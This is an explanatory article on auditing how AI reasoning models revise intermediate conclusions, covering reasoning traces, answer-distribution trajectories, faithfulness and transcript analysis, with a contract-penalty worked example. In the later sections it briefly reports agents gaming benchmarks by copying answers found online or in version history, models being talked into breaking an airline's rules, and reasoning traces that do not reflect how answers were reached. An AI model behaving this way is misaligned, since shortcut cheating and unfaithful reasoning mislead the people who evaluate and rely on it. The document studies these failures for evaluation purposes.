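# Auditing how AI reasoning systems revise their intermediate interpretations

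## What does it mean for an AI system to revise an interpretation?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out extended reasoning before it answers a question or takes an action. This text is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first prominent example. The leading AI companies now sell many such models as agents, which search files, run programs and act on a user's behalf.

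Partway through a task, a reasoning model has usually formed intermediate interpretations, which are provisional readings of what the question asks, what a term means or what a document shows. It also reaches intermediate conclusions, which are claims or candidate answers that later steps may build on. A revision is a change in either, whether or not it is stated in the trace. Auditing revisions involves finding these changes, checking whether they were real and justified, and establishing who is accountable for the result.

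### How a model produces a trace

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in everything written so far and computes a probability for each possible next token. A sampling step picks one, the software appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the result. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) writes this loop as S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k)), where S(k) is the text after k rounds, M is the model and ⊕ means "append". S(0) is the user's input. The same loop produces the trace and then the answer. It can run for many rounds. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of more than 15,000 tokens per maths question for one small model.

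Within each round the model also computes activations, the large arrays of numbers that lie between the incoming text and the next token. These do not carry over to the next round, which rebuilds them from the text. In practice software caches them to save work, but the text already determines everything in the cache. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person working on a problem at a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word before each reset. The person would write down partial results, perhaps in a private shorthand, and much of the mental work would never reach the board. Similarly, the activations can contain an interim conclusion that no sentence states, because the model can rebuild it from the same text in every round. Researchers look for such content with a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from activations.

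The written traces have a fairly regular structure, at least in DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found that the model restates the problem, works out an interim answer, goes over that answer in one or more further cycles, and then gives a final answer. The later cycles often open with words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which may be a style learned in training. DeepSeek fine-tuned the model partly on traces that people had filtered and corrected, and Marjanović and colleagues caution that the human-sounding patterns may come from that curation.

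### What an agent carries forward

In an agent, new evidence can arrive in the middle of a trace. When the model calls a tool, such as a file search, the software inserts the result into the text and the model continues from there. A revision can also happen across turns of a conversation, where much depends on what the provider keeps. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a developer guide that uses GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as examples, describes a multi-step conversation in which the system carries over inputs and outputs but discards the reasoning tokens. Anthropic's documentation describes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the developer's program passes back unchanged in later turns. For long conversations, Anthropic also offers "compaction", which summarises older turns and keeps recent ones word for word, so the summary may include a conclusion but omit the grounds for it.

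Many agents also save notes to a memory that persists between sessions. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) notes that an agent's beliefs may then be spread across explicit memory, retrieved context, accumulated summaries and the model's own parameters. Correcting a belief in one of these places leaves the others unchanged.

### A late delivery

Suppose a company asks a reasoning model whether a supplier owes a penalty. The order was worth 50,000 euros, the goods were due on 31 March, and the contract sets a 2% penalty for late delivery. The supplier dispatched the goods on 28 March and the buyer received them on 3 April. The model takes "delivery" to mean dispatch, concludes that the goods were on time and sets the penalty at zero. Then it finds a clause that defines delivery as receipt by the buyer.

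| | Before the clause | After the clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading of "delivery" | dispatch, 28 March | receipt, 3 April |
| Conclusion | on time | three days late |
| Penalty | 0 | 1,000 euros |

Each row depends on the one above it, but nothing in the generation loop guarantees that a change in the top row reaches the bottom one. The old sentences about punctuality and a zero penalty are still in the text the model reads each round, and the new penalty appears only if the model works it out in later tokens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) compares maps and sentences as possible structures for human beliefs. Moving a mountain on a map immediately changes its distance from everything else, but changing one sentence about the mountain leaves every other sentence as it was until somebody does the inference, and the same is true of traces and stored notes.

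An incomplete revision can measurably reduce a system's accuracy. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, built a simulated supply-chain assistant that received 24 source facts per episode, six of them wrong at first, and saved its own yes-or-no conclusions to memory. They later corrected the wrong facts. Over 462 questions asked after a correction, accuracy was 0.907 when the outdated conclusion stayed in memory and 0.996 when they removed it. Accuracy was 0.991 when they replaced it with an unrelated statement of the same form and length, so almost all of the loss came from the outdated content rather than from having an extra statement in memory. The invented entities and simple logical rules make the result easier to interpret, but the study doesn't show how large the effect would be in a real contracts department.

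*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found similar results with less artificial material, testing models on 400 everyday scenarios in which a newer fact overrides an older one. The models often accepted an outdated assumption when the user's question contained it, and they had trouble recognising that one change should also invalidate related memories. Such errors can reinforce themselves. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes agents that act on a stored conclusion and so generate observations that seem to support it. An agent that had recorded the supplier as punctual because of dispatch dates might keep checking only dispatch dates and treat each one as further proof.

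### Kinds of revision

Small changes to the delivery case let us distinguish five kinds of revision, which need different checks. Each kind also has a lookalike in which the wording goes back and forth but the interpretation stays the same.

The simplest change is correcting a slip. After establishing that the goods were late, the model writes that 2% of 50,000 is 100, then corrects this to 1,000 two lines later. Its reading of the contract and its method stay the same. If it had written 1,000 the first time, added "wait, let me check that" and arrived at 1,000 again, that would be hesitation, because the answer didn't change.

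Switching method means giving up one route to the answer for another. The model might begin by estimating the arrival date from the usual transit time, then drop the estimate and search for the signed receipt. The new method may or may not give a different date. Marjanović and colleagues print a trace in which DeepSeek-R1 counts the ways to seat eight people at a round table when three of them must sit together. It treats the three as a block and gets 720, which is correct. It then fixes one of the three in place and gets 240, because it misses every seating with that person at the end of the trio. A later attempt gives 480. These are real changes of method, and they led the model away from the right answer. Elsewhere in the trace it only hesitates, suggesting another formula and dropping it within a sentence.

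When a model re-reads a problem, the facts stay the same but its interpretation of the question changes. The delivery case is an example if the defining clause was in the prompt from the start and the model overlooked it the first time. Marjanović and colleagues give an example that looks similar, in which a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and "half that much" white. DeepSeek-R1 gets three bolts, checks whether the phrase could be interpreted another way, considers a couple of alternatives and stays at three. This check may be sensible, but it leaves the model's interpretation unchanged.

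When a model retracts a claim because of new evidence, it keeps its interpretation of the question and corrects a fact it relied on. Suppose the model understood "delivery" correctly throughout but relied on a supplier's email giving the arrival date as 30 March, until a tool call returned the warehouse receipt for 3 April. If it notes the conflict but still calculates from 30 March, it has only hesitated, which is a mistake in this case. Reinterpretation and retraction can also occur together. If a file search partway through the task returns the clause that defines "delivery", the model has to reinterpret the term and then retract "on time". To tell these cases apart, an auditor has to know when the clause became available to the model, which is one reason to keep a revision record.

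A silent revision is a change of conclusion that the trace does not acknowledge. For example, the trace puts the penalty at zero, but the answer gives 1,000 and no sentence explains the change. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) give an example from GPT-4o in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. In a word problem about bananas, the model writes the impossible equation y = 2 × y, then two steps later uses y = 2 × 70 = 140 without comment and gets the right total. They searched for such cases in five models without reasoning training, on three sets of maths and science problems, and flagged between 0% and about 2% of the correct responses. They think the models had probably memorised the answers, so this is weak evidence that models often correct errors silently in ordinary reasoning.

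However, a model can revise an interpretation without using words. Latent reasoning models carry their intermediate steps as numbers instead of text, and *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked which answer such a model favoured at each step. The paper counts a reversal when one answer leads for at least three consecutive steps, a different answer later leads for at least three, and the model finishes on the later one. Reversals occurred in 32% of instances, and 52% of them ended on the correct answer. The definition is also useful for other kinds of models because it depends only on their answers, not their wording.

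Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. They marked every candidate answer in each trace and compared it with the next. More than 90% of the stretches between candidates left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The method begins at the first candidate answer, so it would miss a model re-reading the problem before proposing anything, and competition maths has little of the ambiguous wording found in contracts. Even so, the result rules out treating each "wait" in a trace as a revision. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), which counts such phrases, calls the count a surface measure for the same reason. The stricter annotation rules in *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) require the reasoning to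 update or abandon a stated hypothesis and then change direction.

### Faithfulness and belief

A clearly written revision may not describe what happened in the model. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, call a trace faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on. Their test is whether changing a step that ought to matter changes the answer in the way one would predict. In the delivery case, an auditor could edit the trace to say that the buyer received the goods on 30 March, then let the model continue. The penalty should fall to zero. If it stays at 1,000, the sentences about the receipt date are weak evidence of how the model got its figure.

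Nwadike and colleagues distinguish faithfulness from validity, which concerns whether the steps are correct. A trace is valid but unfaithful if it cites the right clause, compares the right dates and multiplies correctly, when the model actually reached 1,000 because contract puzzles usually end in a penalty. If the model relies on a wrong reading and writes it down, the trace is faithful but invalid.

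Researchers disagree about how much faithfulness to expect from a trace. Levy and colleagues hold that a trace stores state for the next round of computation and is not a faithful explanation. They give the example of a program that computes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 but writes each number with ten added and subtracts the ten when it reads the number back. The program computes correctly, but anyone who takes its written numbers at face value is misled. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports a similar view from Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who calls the intermediate text "mumblings", and a contrary one from Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who says the company's model reasons as a human would. Nwadike and colleagues treat faithfulness as something to measure and improve. Their position is more useful to an auditor, who has to assess a particular trace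 and gets little help from general claims about traces.

In an audit, "belief" means a measurable disposition to give one answer rather than another, with no claim about inner experience. This resembles dispositional accounts of belief in philosophy, which hold that to believe something is to be disposed to assent to it and to act as though it were true. An auditor can measure a system's dispositions without deciding whether those accounts are correct.

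*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) shows that measuring a model's degree of belief can work. Smolin and Wilder gave each model 16 differently worded prompts about the same case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet, in three settings that included screening patients for kidney disease. They fitted a single number per case to represent the model's degree of belief. For highly capable models, that number ranked held-out responses with a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. The fit was much worse for weaker models, and their decisions shifted with the framing of the question, so an auditor should question those models in more than one way.

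Smolin and Wilder also found that the disposition changes as the model reasons. They sampled several stretches of reasoning about one case from each of two models and asked for a probability after each stretch. About half of the variation in the replies depended on which stretch came before. The same approach would work on the delivery case. An auditor could stop the trace just after "on time", make the model answer at once, and repeat this after the clause. Comparing the two answers would show whether the model's conclusion changed, regardless of what the trace contains between those points.

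### The tasks of an audit

One of the three tasks in auditing revisions is to track changes, which means establishing what the system concluded at each stage, what replaced that conclusion, and what triggered the replacement. For the delivery case, the finished account would show how the reading, the conclusion and the penalty each changed after the clause appeared, and whether the system acknowledged these changes in its trace.

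An audit can also judge how well a system recovers from error. A revision may repair a mistake, introduce one, or correct an interpretation without changing the conclusion drawn from it, such as the zero penalty. The pattern of revisions matters as well as the outcome. In 6,000 traces from one small model on competition maths, *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) distinguished isolated repairs from bursts of repeated revision, and found more late bursts in the traces that ended in a wrong answer.

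The remaining task is to assign responsibility. Suppose the agent saved "delivered on time" to memory before it reached the clause, and a month later a payment system released the full 50,000 euros because of that note. The developer trained the model, the company connected it to the payment system, and an employee may have approved the transfer. Which of them should have caught the outdated note depends on what each could see and change.

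## What does a score on the final answer leave out?

Most tests of AI systems compare each final answer with an answer key and report the share that match. In the delivery case, such a test would give full marks to any model that answered 1,000 euros, whether it took "delivery" to mean receipt from the start, misread the term and then corrected itself, or guessed.

To tell such runs apart, an auditor has to measure something at several points along the trace. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) propose tracking the probability of every possible final answer as the trace grows. This extends earlier resampling work such as *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), which looked for single tokens where the likely outcome changes abruptly.

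### Measuring a trajectory

The researcher takes one ordinary trace, cuts it at regular checkpoints, starting before any reasoning, and has the model continue from each checkpoint many times. Because sampling is random, the continuations can reach different answers. If 12 of 16 continuations from one checkpoint end in "1,000 euros", the estimated probability of that answer at that point is 0.75. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues placed a checkpoint every 16 tokens and drew 16 continuations from each.

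Let pₖ(a) be the probability of answer a at checkpoint k, where checkpoint 0 comes before the reasoning and checkpoint m comes at its end. The entropy H(pₖ) = −Σ pₖ(a) ln pₖ(a) measures how widely the probability is spread. The effective support, exp(H(pₖ)), is roughly the number of answers still in contention. It is 1 when a single answer has all the probability and 2 when two answers each have probability 1/2.

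A switch occurs when the leading answer, the one with the highest probability, changes between neighbouring checkpoints. Answers can tie, so the paper defines a switch as any change in the set of leading answers, Dₖ.

Probability can also move a long way without changing the leader. The paper therefore defines a distance between two distributions, d(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|, which is the amount of probability that must move to turn p into q. The path length V is the sum of these distances between neighbouring checkpoints. Directness is the distance from start to finish divided by V. It is 1 for a run that never backtracks and 0 for a run that moves but ends where it began.

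The commitment time is the earliest point, measured as a fraction of the trace, from which one answer's probability stays above a threshold until the end. The paper's results use a threshold of 0.8. If no answer stays above it, the run has no commitment time.

### Two runs with the same score

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and A is correct. An auditor measures two runs at three evenly spaced checkpoints, and both runs end with answer A.

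| Measure | Formula | Run 1 | Run 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of A | pₖ(A) | 0.8, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 |
| Entropy | H(pₖ) | 0.50, 0.69, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.69, 0.50 |
| Effective support | exp(H(pₖ)) | 1.65, 2, 1.65 | 1.65, 2, 1.65 |
| Switches | changes in Dₖ | 2 | 2 |
| Path length | V = Σ d(pₖ, pₖ₊₁) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Directness | d(p₀, pₘ) / V | 0 | 1 |
| Time of commitment | first point at 0.8 or more for good | 1 (the end) | 1 (the end) |

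Entropy is the same whether A has 0.8 and B has 0.2 or the other way round, so the two runs have the same entropy at every checkpoint. Each run also moves 0.3 of the probability twice and has two switches, because the set of leading answers changes when the run enters the tie in the middle and again when it leaves. Only directness differs, because run 1 starts with the right answer ahead, moves to a tie and then returns, while run 2 moves steadily from the wrong answer to the right one.

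Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove the general point. Anyone with the trajectory can calculate the final leading answer from pₘ alone and the entropy at each checkpoint from pₖ alone. Their example pairs show that neither summary is enough to recover the trajectory. In one pair, both runs end on A, but A's probability stays at 0.9 in one run and climbs from 0.1 to 0.4 to 0.9 in the other, so the entropy curves differ. In another pair, A stays at 0.9 in one run and at 0.1 in the other, which gives identical entropy curves but different final answers. Runs 1 and 2 have the same final answer and the same entropy curve, so even an evaluator who recorded both could not tell the runs apart.

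### Four ways to succeed and four to fail

An evaluator who knows the correct answer can also see from the trajectory how a run succeeded or failed. The paper distinguishes eight mechanisms by when the correct answer was in the lead, counting ties as leading.

| Mechanism | Correct answer leads at the start | Correct answer leads at the end | What happens between | Answer given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
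| Stable success | yes | yes | keeps the lead | right |
| Detour success | yes | yes | loses the lead for a time | right |
| Rescue | no | yes | gains the lead | right |
| Fragile success | either | no | any | right |
| Never discovered | no | no | never leads | wrong |
| Escape | yes | no | loses the lead | wrong |
| Failed rescue | no | no | leads for a time | wrong |
| Stochastic miss | either | yes | any | wrong |

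Run 1 is a stable success and run 2 is a rescue. Fragile successes and stochastic misses occur because the model samples its answer after the reasoning is complete, so it sometimes gives a less likely answer. In a fragile success, the correct answer has a probability below one half when the reasoning ends, so reruns from that point would fail more often than they succeed. An accuracy score counts a fragile success the same as a stable one.

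Near a tie, a small change in probability can change the label. If A's middle value in run 1 had been 0.49, the run would have been labeled a detour success. An auditor can't make that distinction with 16 continuations, because if the true probability is exactly 0.5, fewer than eight continuations will end in A about 40% of the time.

### Results from sixteen models

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tested sixteen open-weight models (models with downloadable parameters), ranging from 1.5 to 34 billion parameters, on school-level arithmetic problems (GSM8K and SVAMP), multiple-choice science questions (ARC) and competition algebra problems (the algebra part of MATH). Models with similar accuracy often had markedly different mixtures of the eight mechanisms. When different models answered the same question, traces with closely matching entropy curves could still have different leading answers.

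For every measure, differences between traces from the same model on the same benchmark accounted for the largest share of the variance, about 60% for switches per step. The researchers conclude that a model has no single characteristic way of reasoning about a task. That may be right, but they sampled only one trace per question, so this share combines differences between questions with differences between runs. It also includes noise from estimating each probability with 16 samples.

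The most accurate quarter of model and benchmark pairs averaged 78.8% correct and 240 tokens per trace. Models in these pairs kept fewer answers in contention, switched between them less and committed earlier than the average for the same benchmark. The quarter with the shortest traces averaged 56 tokens and had the opposite profile. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues take this as evidence that the best profile depends on the goal. However, the short traces were right only 18.6% of the time, which looks more like weak models stopping early than efficient reasoning.

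In six matched pairs of models, the version trained to follow instructions switched less, committed earlier and was more accurate than the base version. More random sampling spread the probability more widely and delayed commitment. An auditor comparing trajectories from two systems therefore has to use the same sampling settings for both.

### Cost and noise

A longer trace needs more checkpoints and longer continuations from each, so the number of generated tokens grows roughly with the square of the trace's length. At the paper's settings, a 240-token trace requires 256 continuations and about 30,000 generated tokens. A trace of 15,000 tokens, the length Felder and colleagues cite for a small reasoning model, would require about 15,000 continuations and more than 110 million generated tokens. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues capped generation at 600 tokens, and their sixteen models include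 only one specialised reasoning model, a small one derived from DeepSeek-R1.

The results may therefore not carry over to long traces on hard problems. The method also needs answers that software can sort into distinct labels, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. It would work for the size of the supplier's penalty, but it would need further development to handle a memo on whether to renew the contract. The auditor must be able to restart the model from the middle of a trace, which is easiest with open weights.

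In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) studied how many samples the method needs, generating 1.77 billion tokens on 100 multiple-choice questions with two models. With hundreds of continuations per position, the curves became mostly smooth, apart from a few sudden changes. Most of the jitter in measurements with fewer samples was sampling noise, which halves only when the number of samples quadruples. With two equally likely answers and 16 continuations, neighbouring estimates differ by 0.14 on average even when nothing has changed, so noise alone lengthens the path and lowers directness.

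Bigelow and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by detecting sudden changes and averaging over neighbouring positions between them. With five samples per position, this smoothing was about as accurate as taking five times as many samples without it. It did slightly worse than the raw data at the largest changes, which are the ones an auditor most wants to find. Near sudden changes, placing checkpoints 16 tokens apart more than doubled the error compared with placing them four tokens apart.

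The method in *STEP* (2026) takes less compute than generating continuations, but it measures a different quantity. It appends the words "Final Answer:" to the cut trace and reads the probabilities of the candidate answers in a single pass.

### Where a run will end and what it concludes now

A sampled trajectory forecasts the answer a run will end with, but the model may give a different answer if stopped partway. Suppose the clause defining "delivery" was in the prompt from the start and the model nearly always notices it eventually. Continuations sampled just after the words "on time" would mostly end at 1,000 euros. Since 1,000 would be the most likely final answer throughout, the run would count as a stable success even though the trace contained a wrong intermediate conclusion. Forced answering, which makes the model answer immediately, might produce zero just after "on time".

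Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, show that a score on the final answer can miss a large change in a model's intermediate answer. They took 90 points at which a small reasoning model held the correct answer to a maths problem, and inserted a sentence that claimed an earlier error and gave a wrong answer. The model was right 32.2% of the time when forced to answer immediately and 93.6% of the time when allowed to continue, compared with 94.4% when it continued without the inserted sentence. Letting the model continue is the better test of whether the final answer is safe, but the immediate answer matters more for an agent that might save a note or make a payment halfway through.

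Zhou and colleagues also prove that an exact forecast of the final outcome has no predictable drift. If a rise in the probability were foreseeable, the forecast should already have been higher. So if A starts at 0.8, one run in five will end on another answer. Some escapes must therefore occur even if further reasoning does no harm on average, and counting them does not measure the harm.

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella and colleagues (2026) define harmful overthinking as reaching a correct answer and then reasoning to a wrong one. To estimate how common this is, Zhou and colleagues took 379 points where the same small model had reached a correct answer in its reasoning, and ran four fresh continuations from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. At 348 of the points, all four continuations kept the correct answer, and most of the losses came from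 a few problems.

This seems to conflict with the common finding that accuracy falls as traces get longer. Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall to models finishing easy problems early, so that the traces still running are mostly attempts at hard ones. For the small model, accuracy among unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Traces that kept going improved by 8.5 points over that range, but the average lost 16.8 points because successful traces had finished and dropped out. Breaking a score down by trace length can therefore make it look as if models are abandoning correct answers when most are not.

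### Do only outcomes matter?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that the path is worth measuring, since users want right answers and knowing the path may do little to produce more of them. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, an ideal rule that used the correct answer to stop each trace at its best checkpoint would have gained only 1.8 points for one model and 2.5 for another. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, describe a related objection, "a win is a win". On this view, succeeding by an unforeseen shortcut is itself a sign of capability, and evaluators shouldn't dictate methods. They can test separately for costly actions or poor self-correction.

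Kirgis and colleagues answer that this confuses evaluation with deployment. A benchmark is useful because it predicts how a system will behave elsewhere, and that prediction depends on how the system succeeded. Web-browsing agents have found a benchmark's dataset online and copied the answers. Coding agents have found the fix in a project's version history. Neither method would work on a problem that nobody has solved yet.

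The prediction matters most where no one can check the answer, which is often why people consult the system. Automated checks may also cover only part of what users need. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source software to review 296 AI-written code changes without telling them who wrote each one (*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026). It estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the benchmark's automated tests, after adjusting for how often they reject good human work. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, while others broke other code or failed to fix the problem. METR doesn't regard this as a fixed limit on capability, since the agents had no chance to respond to feedback. The newest model tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

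Even a verified answer can rest on bad reasoning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, had mathematics graduate students grade the solutions that two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, gave to 146 competition problems. The answers were correct in 80.1% of cases, but the graders found the reasoning sound in only 39.7%. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, 13 of 31 answers were correct and none had sound reasoning. One common fault was to try a few examples, spot a pattern and assume that it held in general. Such faults matter to someone who wants to apply the method to another problem, though they may not matter to someone who needs only the number.

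*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports a similar pattern on easier material. Between 50% and 69% of the correct answers from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters fell below the paper's cut-off for sound reasoning, though this range depends on the cut-off chosen. Both papers assess the written reasoning, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

Intermediate conclusions can themselves cause harm when someone uses them before the final answer arrives. Chae and colleagues' supply-chain assistant lost accuracy because it had saved a conclusion that later proved wrong. A customer-service agent can change a booking correctly while telling the customer about a refund policy that doesn't exist, and a benchmark that checks only the database will record a success.

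In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for such cases in τ-bench, which tests agents on requests from simulated airline and retail customers. For the three models they tested, between 27% and 78% of recorded successes failed at least one of six further checks, and applying these checks changed the models' ranking. They call these successes "corrupt", a strong word for a category that includes leaving a customer's question unanswered. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models tested. Still, the checks cover things a customer would care about that the success rate doesn't measure.

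### Reading transcripts

Trajectories record how the likely answer changes, but not what an agent did along the way. Evaluators study that through transcript analysis, also called log analysis, which examines the full record of instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results. Kirgis and colleagues applied it to the airline part of τ-bench with 13 models. They found mistakes or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as answer keys that required the agent to break the written policy. On average, an agent completed 20.8% of the full set in all five attempts, compared with 40.0% of the tasks without these problems, so the original score understated the agents' reliability.

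The transcripts also showed differences between agents with similar scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo did about equally well on the benchmark, but simulated customers were roughly four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's rules. This comparison is based on only 13 tasks.

Failures can be as misleading as successes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examined 6,390 transcripts of nine models attempting cybersecurity tasks. One model did little except refuse in about 30% of its attempts. The benchmark scored every refusal as a failure, so the score couldn't show whether the model could do those tasks.

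Reading transcripts at this scale requires automation, which introduces its own errors. When Kirgis and colleagues asked GPT-5 to find the flawed airline tasks, it flagged 35, and their manual review confirmed 23 of them. They accept that automated judges are imperfect and that long transcripts are expensive to process. But they argue that looking for a specific behaviour in a transcript is easier than completing the task, and that an evaluator learns more from reading a few transcripts closely than from further runs.

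Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, recommend reading some transcripts by hand before building an automated scanner. Their search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed clear refusals that used other language. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which contributed to the guide, describes in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* how it used AI tools to find and fix cases of cheating in its own tests.

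### When a final score is enough

For some purposes, an outcome score is all an evaluator needs. If a company wants to know which of two models solves more arithmetic problems of a familiar kind, can check every answer and will discard the working, examining that working adds effort but little useful information. Scores are also easy enough to collect on thousands of questions, which makes them good at detecting small differences between models. METR has doubts about reading scores literally, but it doesn't advise against using benchmarks to compare models.

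Automating grading can lead evaluators to measure whatever is easy to score, according to *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which represents nine countries and the European Union. The document advises evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, and describes automated tests as particularly useful for screening alongside periodic human review.

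An auditor of revisions could follow the same order, starting with scores for every run. The auditor could then read transcripts mainly where results look odd, such as when a run succeeds in suspiciously few steps or a model solves hard tasks but fails easy ones, both of which Dubois and colleagues single out. A full trajectory takes over 100 million tokens for a long trace, so it makes sense only for the few cases where the auditor needs to know exactly when the likely answer changed.

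## Can revisions be found by reading the written reasoning?

Reading a trace takes far fewer resources than restarting the model thousands of times, so many researchers study revision from the text alone. They look for written revisions, which are explicit changes of course in the trace. Researchers use probes to study the separate question of whether anything changed inside the model at the same moment.

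### Cue words and a judge model

The usual method splits the trace into steps, often one per line or sentence, and uses software to search for cue words such as "wait", "actually" or "I misread". Another language model, called the judge, then follows written instructions to classify whether each passage containing a cue materially changes an earlier plan or claim. People label a sample by hand to check the judge. In the delivery case, the search would flag "wait, the contract defines delivery as receipt", and the judge would count it as a revision. The search should also flag "Wait, let me check the multiplication", followed by the same 1,000 euros, but the judge should reject it.

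d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, applied a version of this method to more than a million traces, with GPT-4o as the judge. They gave each whole trace a single yes or no. A "reasoning shift" required both an explicit cue and a material revision, such as rejecting a hypothesis, switching method or resolving a contradiction. If the judge was unsure, they recorded no shift. Their instructions also told the judge to be conservative because "these events are rare", which is awkward in a study that measures how rare they are.

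Six volunteers labelled 20 maths traces to check the judge, GPT-4o. It matched the majority label on 18 of them, giving a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. One more mismatch would have lowered kappa to about 0.7. The volunteers agreed less with one another, with an average kappa of 0.42 between pairs.

One of the 20 traces shows why people might disagree about whether a trace contains a shift. The problem asks how many values *a* can take if *a* is less than *b*, their greatest common divisor is 210 and their least common multiple is 210³. The model omits 7 from the factors of 210 and concludes that both numbers equal 210. It then notes that this conflicts with *a* being less than *b*, tries another argument and ends with infinitely many values. The correct answer is eight. GPT-4o labelled this a shift, but a reader could equally see one muddled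 argument that never changes direction. The volunteers' definition was also narrower than the judge's, since their instructions asked for a change of method and told them to ignore small fixes.

The agreement figures imply that roughly half of the 20 traces contained a shift, but the judge found shifts in only a few per cent of maths traces overall. False alarms matter more when shifts are rare. If 3% of traces contain a real shift and a judge wrongly flags 3% of the rest, about half of its flags are wrong. The cue search helps by removing many traces before they reach the judge, but a balanced sample of 20 can't show how many false alarms remain.

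### Shifts in a million traces

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro trained three small open models with reinforcement learning and saved copies at regular intervals. They sampled eight attempts at each problem from every copy, at four levels of sampling randomness. All three models attempted MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5B, also attempted cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free one car.

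Shifts appeared in 6.31% of all traces and did not become more common with training. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy was 2.57% in traces with a shift and 16.44% in those without. These results look considerably different when broken down by task.

| Task | Traces | Share with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crosswords | 83,200 | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
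| Maths | 320,000 | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Rush Hour | 320,000 | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All three | 723,200 | 7.6% | 2.57% | 16.44% |

About 83% of the shifts come from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solves with or without a shift, so these traces lower the accuracy of the "shift" group towards zero. Traces without a shift are 6.4 times as likely to be right in the pooled figures, but only 2.3 times as likely in maths. The gap in percentage points is larger in maths (18.35 compared with 13.87) because pooling lowers both accuracies. In crosswords, traces with a shift are more likely to be right.

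Some maths problems are harder than others, so d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro fitted a regression with problem fixed effects, which compares attempts at the same problem. The estimated difference shrank to 8.3 points, so more than half of the raw gap in maths seems to reflect which problems prompt shifts. For crosswords, the same regression gave traces with a shift an advantage of 3.3 points, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

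They also defined a stricter "Aha!" moment, which requires that every earlier copy of the model mostly failed on a problem and rarely shifted, and that a later copy's traces with a shift do better than its average on that problem. Such moments were very rare, and with eight attempts per problem, they can rest on little evidence. In some of the printed examples, only one of the eight attempts contained a shift and only that attempt was right, which counts as a gain of 87.5 percentage points.

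The paper's figures for other models are inconsistent. Its main text gives a shift rate of at most 0.25% for DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, while its tables give between 4.70% and 5.17%. The tables are probably right, because they list the underlying counts and these are consistent, with 793 shifts in 16,000 traces (4.96%) across the four main settings. The lower figure may be left over from an earlier run. The tables also disagree on the shift rate for Qwen2.5-1.5B in maths at the highest of the four randomness settings, with one giving 2.2% and another 0.3%.

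DeepSeek-R1's accuracy is also oddly low. It solved only about 54% of the problems when it did not shift, while Kang and colleagues report scores above 95% for leading models on the same benchmark. The maths prompt included an instruction to stay within 750 output tokens, and if that limit also applied to DeepSeek-R1, it would have cut out most of the model's usual reasoning. The 6.31% figure is best treated as a rate for short traces from small models.

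### Does revising cause the failures?

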